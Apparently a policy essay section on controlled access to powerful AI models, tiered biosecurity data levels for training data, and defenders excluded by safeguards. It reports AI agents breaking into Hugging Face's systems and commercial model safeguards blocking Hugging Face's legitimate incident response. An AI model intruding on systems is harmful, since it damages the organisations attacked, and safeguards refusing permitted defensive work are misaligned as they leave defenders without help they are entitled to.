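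A model can benefit many people even when access to it is restricted. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, and everyone who updated the browser benefited. The best candidates for early access are therefore organizations whose software many people use.

These controls have limits. An approved customer can pass on an exploit, and outsiders can gain access without permission, as some reportedly did with Claude Mythos in April. The companies also choose who gets access, and they may favor large customers over a volunteer who maintains important free software. The WHO meeting listed access requirements, governance and liability among the problems that a system for sharing pathogen research would have to solve. AI companies have solved the problem of distribution, but they still set most of the rules on these other matters themselves.

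### Grading the training data

Some biosecurity researchers want to apply controlled access to data before it reaches a model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The levels then rise with what the data could teach a model:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
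|---|---|
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment |
| 4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural ones |

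Controls would become stricter at higher levels. They could include identity checks, download limits and logs of who used what. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computing facility, which would run them and release only checked results. It would not release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already online. It would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference endorsed the general idea of data controls. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where people can download it anonymously (Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*).

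There is some evidence that this would work in biology. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral data out of training. Both did noticeably worse on related tasks. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it predicted them better. This shows that the data matters and that someone with the weights can train the model on what was left out. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models could learn the dangerous properties from less sensitive data.

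That problem already exists for hacking, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still a capable hacker after Moonshot cut hacking data from its training.

A narrow version might still help. CTF-Dojo needed only a few hundred records of successful attacks to improve its models, so records of a leading model breaking into hardened networks could be valuable training material for a weaker one. Labs produce huge numbers of these records in their tests. They could store them as carefully as the most sensitive biological data and let outside researchers study them on the lab's own computers. For its AES result, Anthropic instead published the model's written reasoning at the point where it found the key idea. A single record about a weakened cipher probably does little harm, but a large collection about attacks on real systems would be much riskier.

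### Defenders left outside

Restricting access can hurt the people it is meant to protect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which helped it work out what had happened.

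Willison calls this incident the strongest case yet that the "imbalance of model availability is hurting our ability to secure our software." The attacking agents ran without the usual filters, while the company under attack had to work around those filters. Criminals with an open-weight model would have the same advantage.

The best reply is that defenders can benefit from the model without all having access to it. If Mozilla and the maintainers of Linux get it first, they can repair software that thousands of excluded companies use. A general release would give attackers the model on the same day, just as the open-weight model that helped Hugging Face was also available to criminals. Attackers could then start using it before most companies had installed any patches.

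This reply works for shared software but not for code that only one company runs. Nobody at Mozilla was going to check Hugging Face's internal systems. A company in that position needs its own access, and may not know this until an attack has begun, when it has no time for a long application.

Approval in advance would have helped Hugging Face, as would safeguards that distinguish reading an attack log from launching an attack. Developers could also offer emergency access, with staff who can confirm within an hour or so that a request comes from the company under attack. An attacker might try to impersonate the victim, so the developer would have to call a known contact at the company and limit the model to analyzing evidence. Emergency access would still exclude organizations the developer can't verify quickly, which is one reason defenders will still want open-weight models.
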